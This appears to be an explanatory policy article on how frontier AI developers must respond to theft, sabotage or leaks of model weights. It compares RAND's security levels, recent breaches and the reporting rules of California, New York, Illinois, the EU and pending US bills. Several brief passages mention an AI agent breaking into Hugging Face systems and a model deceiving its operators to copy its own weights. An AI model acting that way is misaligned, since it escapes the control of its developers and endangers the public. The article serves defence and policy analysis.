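# Incident response and recovery duties for frontier AI model weights

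## Model weights and the ways they can be compromised

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until an artificial intelligence (AI) model writes, reasons or codes well, and they hold what the model has learned. Developers store them as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer. Laws and bills in the United States have begun to require frontier developers to deal with theft, damage or leaks of these files. Frontier developers are companies that train models above a legal threshold, commonly 10^26 computing operations. A duty of incident response and recovery requires the developer to prepare for such an event, respond when it happens, and restore its systems to a state that can be trusted.

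### What the files hold and where they sit

A model's weights are the product of computing power, data and years of algorithmic improvement, all of which are expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, gave reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights can use the model without gathering those inputs again. They need only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and it put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These prices are two years old, but theft is attractive because running a copy costs so much less than making the model.

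RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, or more than eighteen days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second. RAND therefore counts size as a help to the defender, since a long transfer gives monitoring systems more time to detect it, and recommends hardware limits on output rate for well-protected systems. An intruder who can compress the weights first, with some loss of quality, can shorten the transfer.

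A model's weights also usually exist in more than one copy. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while inference has to scale across rented chips, shared data centers and many locations, using checkpoints that stay the same across millions of requests. Weights used for inference are therefore more exposed to theft, but they are probably easier to check for tampering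 because a file that should never change can be compared with a reference copy, while weights in training change at every step.

Backups of model weights protect against loss, but each one gives attackers another copy to steal. Spare copies with weaker protection are among the 38 attack routes in RAND's catalog. RAND advises holding all copies on a small number of monitored systems. This also helps after a breach, because a developer must know where its copies were to work out which ones an intruder could reach.

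### Theft, sabotage and unauthorized disclosure

Securing model weights means protecting their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people have the weights. Integrity means that nobody has changed them without authorization, and availability means that the developer can use them when it needs to. A compromise is any event after which the developer can no longer assume that all three hold.

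Theft occurs when someone with no right to the weights copies them and keeps the copy; statutes often call this "exfiltration". It breaks secrecy but not integrity or availability, so it is easy to miss. If an intruder copies a finished model to servers in another country, the developer still has its files, the service runs as before, and customers notice nothing. Fixing the security flaw prevents further copying, but nobody can recall the copy already taken. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that the thief could then remove the model's safeguards, free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate company. Much of the response to theft therefore concerns people outside the developer, who may need warning about what the thief can now do.

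Sabotage is the deliberate alteration, corruption, deletion or locking of the weights, or of the training process that produces them. Alteration compromises integrity, while deletion and locking compromise availability. For example, an employee with a grudge might replace the model that customers use with a version that behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer can in principle recover by loading a known-good copy, which is one that evidence shows was made before the tampering or was unaffected by it. That evidence is hard to get, because if the tampering went on for months before anyone noticed (an interval called the dwell time), recent backups may contain it too.

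Replacing altered weights does not undo what the altered copy did while it was in use. The coding company Cursor had this problem with ordinary software in October 2026. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker placed a tampered build of a coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about eleven hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Cursor removed the build, but those users still had to check their own machines for a backdoor.

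Unauthorized disclosure is the release of weights to people not entitled to them, whether by an insider, by a partner or by mistake. Like theft, it breaks secrecy, but the copy may also spread in public, for example if a partner with permission to run a model posts the files on a download site. According to Bengio and colleagues, hosting platforms can take down public weights, which is a real barrier to casual misusers, but motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or reposted. Speed matters more here than after a quiet theft because the longer the weights stay online, the more people the developer cannot identify will have copies.

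One intrusion can raise several of these problems at once, and evidence on one does not settle the others. For example, a developer can show that its weights are unaltered without showing that nobody copied them. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a public host of AI models. The company's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials, which is a matter of secrecy, and separately reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

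Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. US agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation in its catalog of attack routes because it counts mimicry of the weights as well as copying. Since no file leaves the developer in distillation, the developer responds by monitoring customer accounts and limiting queries rather than by tracing a stolen copy.

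### The stages of a response, and the two duties

Security teams commonly divide incident response into six stages, though the names vary. During preparation, before any incident, the team settles who makes decisions, who is on call and which systems they may shut down. Detection means establishing that an incident has happened. Containment means stopping it from getting worse, and investigation means working out how the intruder got in and what they reached. Recovery means returning systems and weights to a trustworthy state. In the last stage, learning, the organization changes whatever allowed the incident. The stages overlap because a team usually has to contain an intrusion before understanding it.

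A breach at NEAR AI, a company that runs AI models on its own servers, shows most of the incident response sequence on a small scale. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in the software that serves the models to run code on one inference server. The company closed off the access, paused its cloud service during the investigation, revoked sessions and credentials, and took one product offline. It then patched every inference server, completed a forensic review and reopened the cloud service. The server used confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator during processing, but the flaw was in software inside the shield. NEAR AI says it therefore now examines that software as rigorously as the shield itself.

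The attacker at NEAR AI took account details and keys, with no mention of weights being taken, which made containment much easier. A stolen key stops working once the company revokes it, but there is no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. A response plan borrowed from ordinary data breaches will therefore cover the developer's own systems well but not the stolen copy of the weights.

A developer can have two legal duties for the same model weights, one to prevent a compromise and one to deal with it. The first covers the defenses in place beforehand, such as encryption, access limits, guards and staff vetting. The second covers what the developer does from the first warning onward and the preparation that makes this possible. A developer can meet the first duty and fail the second, for instance when a capable intruder defeats reasonable defenses and the company then spends two weeks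 deciding who should call the authorities. The reverse also happens, when a careless developer discovers its mistake early and handles it well. Compliance with each duty therefore needs separate evidence, and a law that requires only "reasonable security" may leave the second duty unclear.

People who work in the field appear to consider the second duty cost-effective. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance, and incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, and an expert ranking does not test whether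 playbooks work. Bengio and colleagues describe response protocols for cybersecurity incidents as relatively mature but find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures perform in an AI setting.

### RAND's security levels and why prevention falls short

The usual yardstick for prevention is RAND's set of five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to develop them. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs. SL2 covers most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and SL3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A system at SL4 can likely withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND lists benchmark measures for each level and states that they are guidance,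 not a compliance regime. Some are response measures: basic incident response ability at SL1, protocols and funding for rapid response at SL2, and frequent checks for signs of compromise at SL3.

RAND's security levels measure little besides protection against theft. RAND deliberately excluded the integrity and availability of models, along with planning to limit the harm after a model is stolen. A developer could therefore claim a high level in good faith and still have no tested way to restore a sabotaged model.

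Even against theft, a system that meets the definitions is only "likely" to hold. RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and it warns that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. For illustration, if a defense stopped 95% of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts would get through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. RAND also names US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security.

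Nobody outside the companies knows with confidence where they stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that no company states this publicly. If the guess is roughly right, most of them could not stop a determined state agency. According to the newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is still prototyping a version of the top level that companies could adopt. Bengio and colleagues expect some of the necessary work, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years. Until that work is done, companies will have to rely on response and recovery to deal with attacks they cannot prevent.

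### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. In 2024, RAND described at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. The two statements are probably consistent, because such leaks count as unauthorized disclosure rather than theft.

No confirmed theft from a frontier developer seems to have come to light between then and mid-November 2026. The nearest case is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and linked it to a financially motivated criminal group. The second began on October 23 at an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and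 development machines. A day later, the attackers used that access to reach the machines and run their own workload. The stolen customer data had further effects, and a key exposed by Fireworks set off the chain of events behind the tampered extension at Cursor.

Reports differ on whether model weights were taken from Fireworks AI. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's confirmation that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, explicitly lists model weights. So does the Russian business outlet Инк, which attributes the list to Fireworks. The intruders therefore probably obtained some kind of weights. However, Fireworks is not a frontier developer. Инк says it gives developers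 access to openly available models, and none of these reports mentions unreleased frontier model weights.

The scarcity of known compromises is weak evidence that frontier weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. A state that had copied a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

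## What current laws and bills require

California has the only AI-specific law now in force in the United States that requires frontier developers to report stolen model weights to the authorities, and it requires a report only if the theft has led to death or injury. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois law has the same condition. Two bills in Congress would require reports even when no one has been hurt. General laws on cyber incidents may still apply, but they were not written with model weights in mind.

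### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

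Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Two of the ten topics the framework must cover are directly relevant to weights. One is the cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The other is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

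Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

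New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a much wider trigger. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the incidents in the version that passed the legislature in 2025 included theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and escape of a frontier model's weights. An incident did not have to cause harm, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", where critical harm means mass casualties or very large damage. "Inadvertent release" would have covered an employee posting weights online by mistake, which the other US texts do not clearly cover.

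New York will not enforce that version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) then repealed and replaced the whole article. According to Morrison Foerster, the new text adopts California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Enforcement starts in January 2027. IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting* describes the same four-item report as California's and notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act.

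The amended weight clause reportedly applies only if death or injury also occurs, and the deadline is reportedly 72 hours for most incidents and 24 hours for imminent danger. These details come from a secondary source, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, so developers should check them against the official text of S8828.

The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Summaries give both 2027 and 2028 as its start date, and each is right for some duties. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois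 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for both duties. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so developers must report incidents from January 1, 2027.

Throughout 2027, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents but not yet to describe how they would respond to one. The gap is probably small in practice, since a large developer that does business in California already needs a framework there.

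Illinois repeats California's weight clause word for word but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The period also starts earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California counts from discovery. Developers must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. A pre-enactment print of the bill sets the penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and applies it only to large developers. Even for a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer would have to report but would face no civil penalty under that section for failing to do so.

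### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

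The Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the exfiltration of its weights. They have two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and ten if someone has died. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

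The Code lists exfiltration among the incidents to report within five days, but the act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of weights may have had none of these results. A cautious signatory would still report it, but a reluctant one could argue that no "serious incident" has yet taken place, or that copying a file is not harm to property.

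This definition also supports a wider criticism that EU reporting may miss future incidents. It covers harm that has already happened and is on a fixed list. A near miss, or a theft whose effects appear a year later, may go unreported when a warning would be most useful. The Code's example of exfiltration reduces the problem for companies that sign, but it cannot change the definition in the act.

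### The bills in Congress

As of December 2026, the federal proposals were still pending. The most detailed is U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Its July 22, 2026 text uses the 10^26 threshold and would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A rewrite of the bill has been reported since July, so its terms may change.

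The July text sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. These tests would cover a company that has raised a lot of money and trains large models but sells little. California's revenue test exempts such a company from the heavier duties. Large developers would have to publish a framework covering how they secure nonpublic weights and respond to critical safety incidents.

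Violating the FRONTIER Act's reporting section would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not a thief who runs a stolen copy independently.

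Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals almost entirely with reporting. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and the bill sets no computing threshold. Someone who substantially modifies a covered model, for example by fine-tuning it, could also be covered. Developers would have to report incidents to the Secretary within seven days, or sooner where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The penalty would be up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

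The AI Incident Reporting Act covers more stages of a theft than any of the other US texts. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to weights, theft, and attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success. They would also have to report evidence that someone had exfiltrated or "materially compromised" the weights, and signs that a model was trying to exfiltrate its own weights. A separate clause would require them to report a theft that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but failed only for reasons unrelated to their own safeguards. An example might be an intruder who reaches the weight files but loses the connection in a power cut.

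Two other bills are the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and S. 5601 in the Senate. S. 5601 includes sabotage in its list of incidents, while most of the other texts cover sabotage only through broader words such as "modification". Those words clearly cover a hidden change to the weights. They fit deletion or locking less well, although an outsider who deletes the files has usually gained unauthorized access first. An insider who was allowed to open the files and then encrypts them is a harder case.

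A federal law could also change what the states require. California can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer may then comply with that law instead, according to the codified text published by Counsel Stack. Breaking the federal rule would then violate the state law too. Illinois has a similar provision, but only for federal laws that also require independent audits. The FRONTIER Act might qualify in both states. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not require audits and sets a seven-day deadline, so it probably could not replace the Illinois rules.

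### The main texts compared

The table leaves out H.R. 9917 and S. 5601. Its deadlines for the two House bills come from their June and July 2026 texts.

| Text and status | Who is covered | Weight incidents that count | Must harm have followed? | Response, recovery or continuity procedures | Reporting deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Unauthorized access, modification, exfiltration | Yes, death or bodily injury | Response, for large developers; no mention of recovery or continuity | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation |
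| New York RAISE Act, original wording, replaced | Large developers | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, escape | No, but evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Written safety and security protocol | 72 hours | State homeland security division and attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, amended, from January 2027 | Frontier developers; main duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Reportedly as in California | Reportedly yes | Framework broadly like California's | Reportedly 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Designated state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
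| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework from 2028 if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | Yes, death or bodily injury | Response, for large developers, from 2028; no mention of recovery or continuity | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
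| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights | Yes under the act; unclear under the Code | Response and recovery in the Code's security measures | Without undue delay; 5 days for breaches under the Code | EU AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework only for large developers | Unauthorized access, modification, exfiltration | No | Response, for large developers; recovery and continuity not named in the framework duties | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation per day |
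| AI Incident Reporting Act, pending | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Unauthorized access, theft, credible attempts, material compromise, some near misses | No | None; reports describe mitigation | 7 days; sooner if danger is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day |

### Response without recovery

The US texts give little guidance to anyone writing a recovery plan. The laws in California and Illinois require large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they do not mention restoring weights or keeping services running. The FRONTIER Act's framework duties have the same gap, and the AI Incident Reporting Act requires no procedures at all. The EU Code comes closest to covering recovery. Its long list of security measures includes a security team that handles incidents, response and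 recovery after a breach, but it does not set a standard for when weights are safe to use again.

The duty to respond is also narrow in the state laws. California requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Read strictly, the law requires no response plan for a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The separate duty to protect unreleased weights does not fill this gap, because it concerns preventing their transfer. A sensible developer would plan for both cases, but a regulator could struggle to prove that the law required it. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same framework wording, but its definition of an incident does not require injury, so its response duty would cover the copying of weights even if no one is hurt.

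None of these US provisions requires a known-good copy of the weights, a time limit for containment or a practice exercise. A developer could write a single paragraph about its response team and claim to have covered the topic. Outside auditors will eventually test such claims in Illinois, but an auditor checking whether a company followed its framework can only assess what the framework contains.

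California and Illinois require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the Illinois bill sets a penalty for failing to do so. If a company writes that it will compare every checkpoint with a reference copy before restoring service, that promise becomes enforceable. This gives companies a reason to promise less and keep their frameworks vague.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary fix this without another statute. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have to review them at least once a year. Those rules could require tested backups, named decision makers and evidence that restored weights are clean. The Act would also require large developers to register three points of contact with the government, and Illinois requires the same from January 2027. These contacts answer official inquiries,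 but nothing requires them to be reachable in an emergency or to have authority to shut down a system.

The laws also leave out many companies that hold weights. Developers rent machines and let partners run their models, but the reporting duties in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act fall only on developers. If an intruder copies a frontier model from a cloud provider, the developer must report the theft, but the provider has the logs. Without a contract that requires prompt notice, the developer may not learn about the theft until weeks later. Fireworks AI, the hosting company that suffered two intrusions in October 2026, would have had to report as a frontier developer under these three texts only if it had trained a sufficiently large model itself.

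### Whether to wait for harm

The most important difference between the texts is whether an incident must cause harm before it has to be reported. California's wording covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model only when this "results in death or bodily injury". The federal FRONTIER Act has essentially the same list but no condition about harm, so a theft of weights would be reportable under its wording even if nobody is hurt.

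For example, suppose an intruder copies a model in March and the developer finds out in April. In September, a criminal group uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it in April. California's clause would require no report until September at the earliest, after five months in which the state could have warned hospitals. Even then, the duty might not arise, because the copy runs on machines the developer cannot see and the developer may never learn that the attackers used its model.

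California's 24-hour rule does not solve the problem. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. A developer could therefore know that a dangerous group had its model and was preparing an attack, and still have no duty under the weight clause to warn anyone within 24 hours. That duty would arise only after someone had been killed or injured, and only if more people were at imminent risk. The same is true in Illinois, which uses the same definition.

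Other parts of California's definition cover some thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to produce it. A model that tricked its operators and copied its own weights to another server might well meet that description. If an employee copied the same files and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. The stolen copy could be equally dangerous in both cases, so it is hard to see why the public needs a warning only in the first.

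In California, an ordinary theft of model weights by a person does not count as a critical safety incident because of property loss alone, even if the developer values the weights at more than $1 billion. The state also treats the harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident, and its definition of property includes intangible property. But the loss must arise from the model itself doing certain things, such as evading control or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

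A harm test keeps the number of reports low and is simpler to apply, since a death is usually easier to identify than an intrusion. It also suits a law about catastrophic risk, because many thefts may never lead to a catastrophe. But nobody can recall a stolen copy, so most of the useful response to a theft of weights has to happen before the harm.

The FRONTIER Act's wording has the opposite weakness, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness for unauthorized access. Suppose an engineer opens a folder of checkpoints a day after her permission expired, copies nothing and tells her manager. On a literal reading, the developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the federal government, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If many reports look like this, officials may take longer to notice the serious ones.

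The AI Incident Reporting Act counts attempted theft only when the attempt had a credible prospect of success. It defines weights as parameters or other artifacts "sufficient to reproduce" the model, substantially reproduce it, or use it. The FRONTIER Act defines a weight as a single numerical parameter, so an intruder who escapes with a tenth of a model's files has taken weights under that act. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the developer would have to decide whether that tenth was enough to be useful, or else treat the event as a credible attempt. A good compromise might require reports of unauthorized access whenever the developer cannot rule out copying or modification. Developers would then have to report an intruder who erased the logs, but not an engineer who promptly explained that she had accessed the weights by mistake.

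The choice of trigger also affects what the public will learn. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Illinois begins in 2029. If the totals show no weight thefts, this will mean only that nobody reported a theft that led to injury, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the weights are safe.

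### A theft confirmed on a Monday morning

A dated example makes the differences easier to see. A hypothetical large frontier developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU Code. At 09:00 on Monday, January 11, 2027, its investigators confirm that an outside group has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that the model deceived anyone or helped with the theft. In this example, Congress has also enacted the two House bills as written, and their reporting systems are running.

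- **California:** no report is due, because no death or injury has resulted. The same is true in Illinois, and reportedly in New York.
- **FRONTIER Act:** a report is due to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by 09:00 on Thursday, January 14. If the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement by 09:00 on Tuesday, January 12.
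- **EU Code:** a cautious signatory would report to the AI Office by Saturday, January 16, five days after confirmation. Whether it must do so depends on the unsettled meaning of a serious incident.
- **AI Incident Reporting Act:** a report is due to the Secretary of Commerce by Monday, January 18, or earlier if the stolen copy creates an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

These deadlines assume that Monday morning was when the developer first had good reason to believe the weights had been stolen. Investigators usually find evidence of a theft before they can confirm it. Suppose that by 18:00 on Friday, January 8, the team had found an unexplained transfer of two terabytes and an intruder's account with access to the weights. That may already support a reasonable belief. The FRONTIER Act deadline would then be 18:00 on Monday, nine hours after confirmation, and the AI Incident Reporting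 Act deadline would be Friday, January 15. The developer therefore needs to record when it learned each important fact, including those it learned before the official confirmation.

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, March 1, the developer learns that someone used the stolen model in an attack that injured a person. The theft now meets the state definitions. Illinois requires a report to both of its recipients by 09:00 on Thursday, March 4, and New York's deadline is reportedly the same. California's deadline is March 16. If the attack is ongoing and threatens more people, the 24-hour duties also apply. The developer will have to explain a theft it confirmed in January, so it needs to have kept the evidence.

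The developer could still choose to tell California in January. This might be wise, but the report could become public. California exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from its public records law, and a harmless theft is not a critical safety incident. A voluntary report could therefore fall outside that exemption, though other exemptions might cover it. The developer should ask its lawyers before sending technical details.

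### The debate over early reports

One objection to short deadlines is that early reports are often wrong. After three days, a team may know that an intruder reached a server but not whether the intruder took the weights. Accounts of the first Fireworks AI breach still differed weeks later on whether the stolen material included model weights. An agency that acts on a mistaken report could waste time or warn the wrong people. A developer might also fear that correcting a report later will look like admitting it misled the government.

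Current laws and bills largely deal with incomplete facts by allowing developers to report in stages. California and Illinois let a developer amend its first report, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further by directing the Secretary to design rules for cases in which "relevant facts are incomplete" and by requiring further reports as new information arrives. Under rules like these, a developer can file a useful first report stating that an intruder had access to the weights for six hours and that the developer does not yet know whether the intruder took any files.

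Another objection is that if a developer reports how an intruder got in before it has fixed the flaw, anyone who obtains the report can use the same route. Attackers also target government agencies, and a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would want to know how much the developer has discovered. The objection is stronger against the AI Incident Reporting Act, which requires the suspected attacker, the method of attack and the vulnerability, as far as the developer knows them, than against California's four-item report, which does not have to name a vulnerability.

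All four texts protect the confidentiality of reports to some extent, but unevenly. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies after considering the security risks. The AI Incident Reporting Act exempts reports from disclosure and requires secure procedures, but the Secretary must also inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of an urgent report within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need to know, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. It expressly exempts independent assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports, which could be withheld only under that law's general exemptions.

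Developers may be more reluctant to report early because they fear lawsuits than because they fear hackers. The AI Incident Reporting Act bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to threats. The developer remains liable for the underlying conduct if someone proves it from independent information. The reporting sections in California and Illinois have no comparable protection, so companies there have a reason to let their lawyers edit the first report heavily, which can delay it and make it less informative.

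On balance, the objections are good reasons to limit what an early report contains and who receives it, but much weaker reasons for a long deadline. A developer that waits 15 days will have more facts, but its report will contain more sensitive detail, and anyone who needed a warning will have gone without one. A better rule would require a brief notice within 72 hours stating which model is affected, what kind of compromise the developer suspects and whether anyone is in immediate danger. The developer could send technical details through a secure channel after closing the route the intruder used. But if other developers have the same flaw, they need those details sooner, and the government should be able to ask for them.

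## Writing the response plan before an incident

A developer can send a useful notice within 72 hours only if it already knows where its weights are, who investigates and who may speak to the government. It has to settle these points in writing beforehand, because a team responding to an intrusion has no time to work them out.

### The 2023 proposal and what followed

In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed the four-part response process for AI developers. They adapted its stages, which are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up, from an incident guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used "deployment corrections" to mean restrictions on a model already in use, from blocking one user or capping prompts per hour to a complete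 shutdown.

The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues deals with models that prove dangerous after release and covers theft only briefly. Every correction they propose depends on the developer controlling access to the model. They acknowledge that a developer loses this control once someone exfiltrates the weights, and they leave that problem to security experts. Their process and their thinking about who decides still apply to a response plan for weights.

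*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023 and found incident response among the gaps. Official guidance has moved slowly since. NIST revised its general incident guide in 2025, and the US government, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to include AI in response standards. At a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, listed model theft as a cybersecurity incident and announced two workstreams, one to update response practices for attacks on AI and the other to cover misuse and malfunction. Robert Saul, who manages customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, wrote in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that organizations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their response plans.

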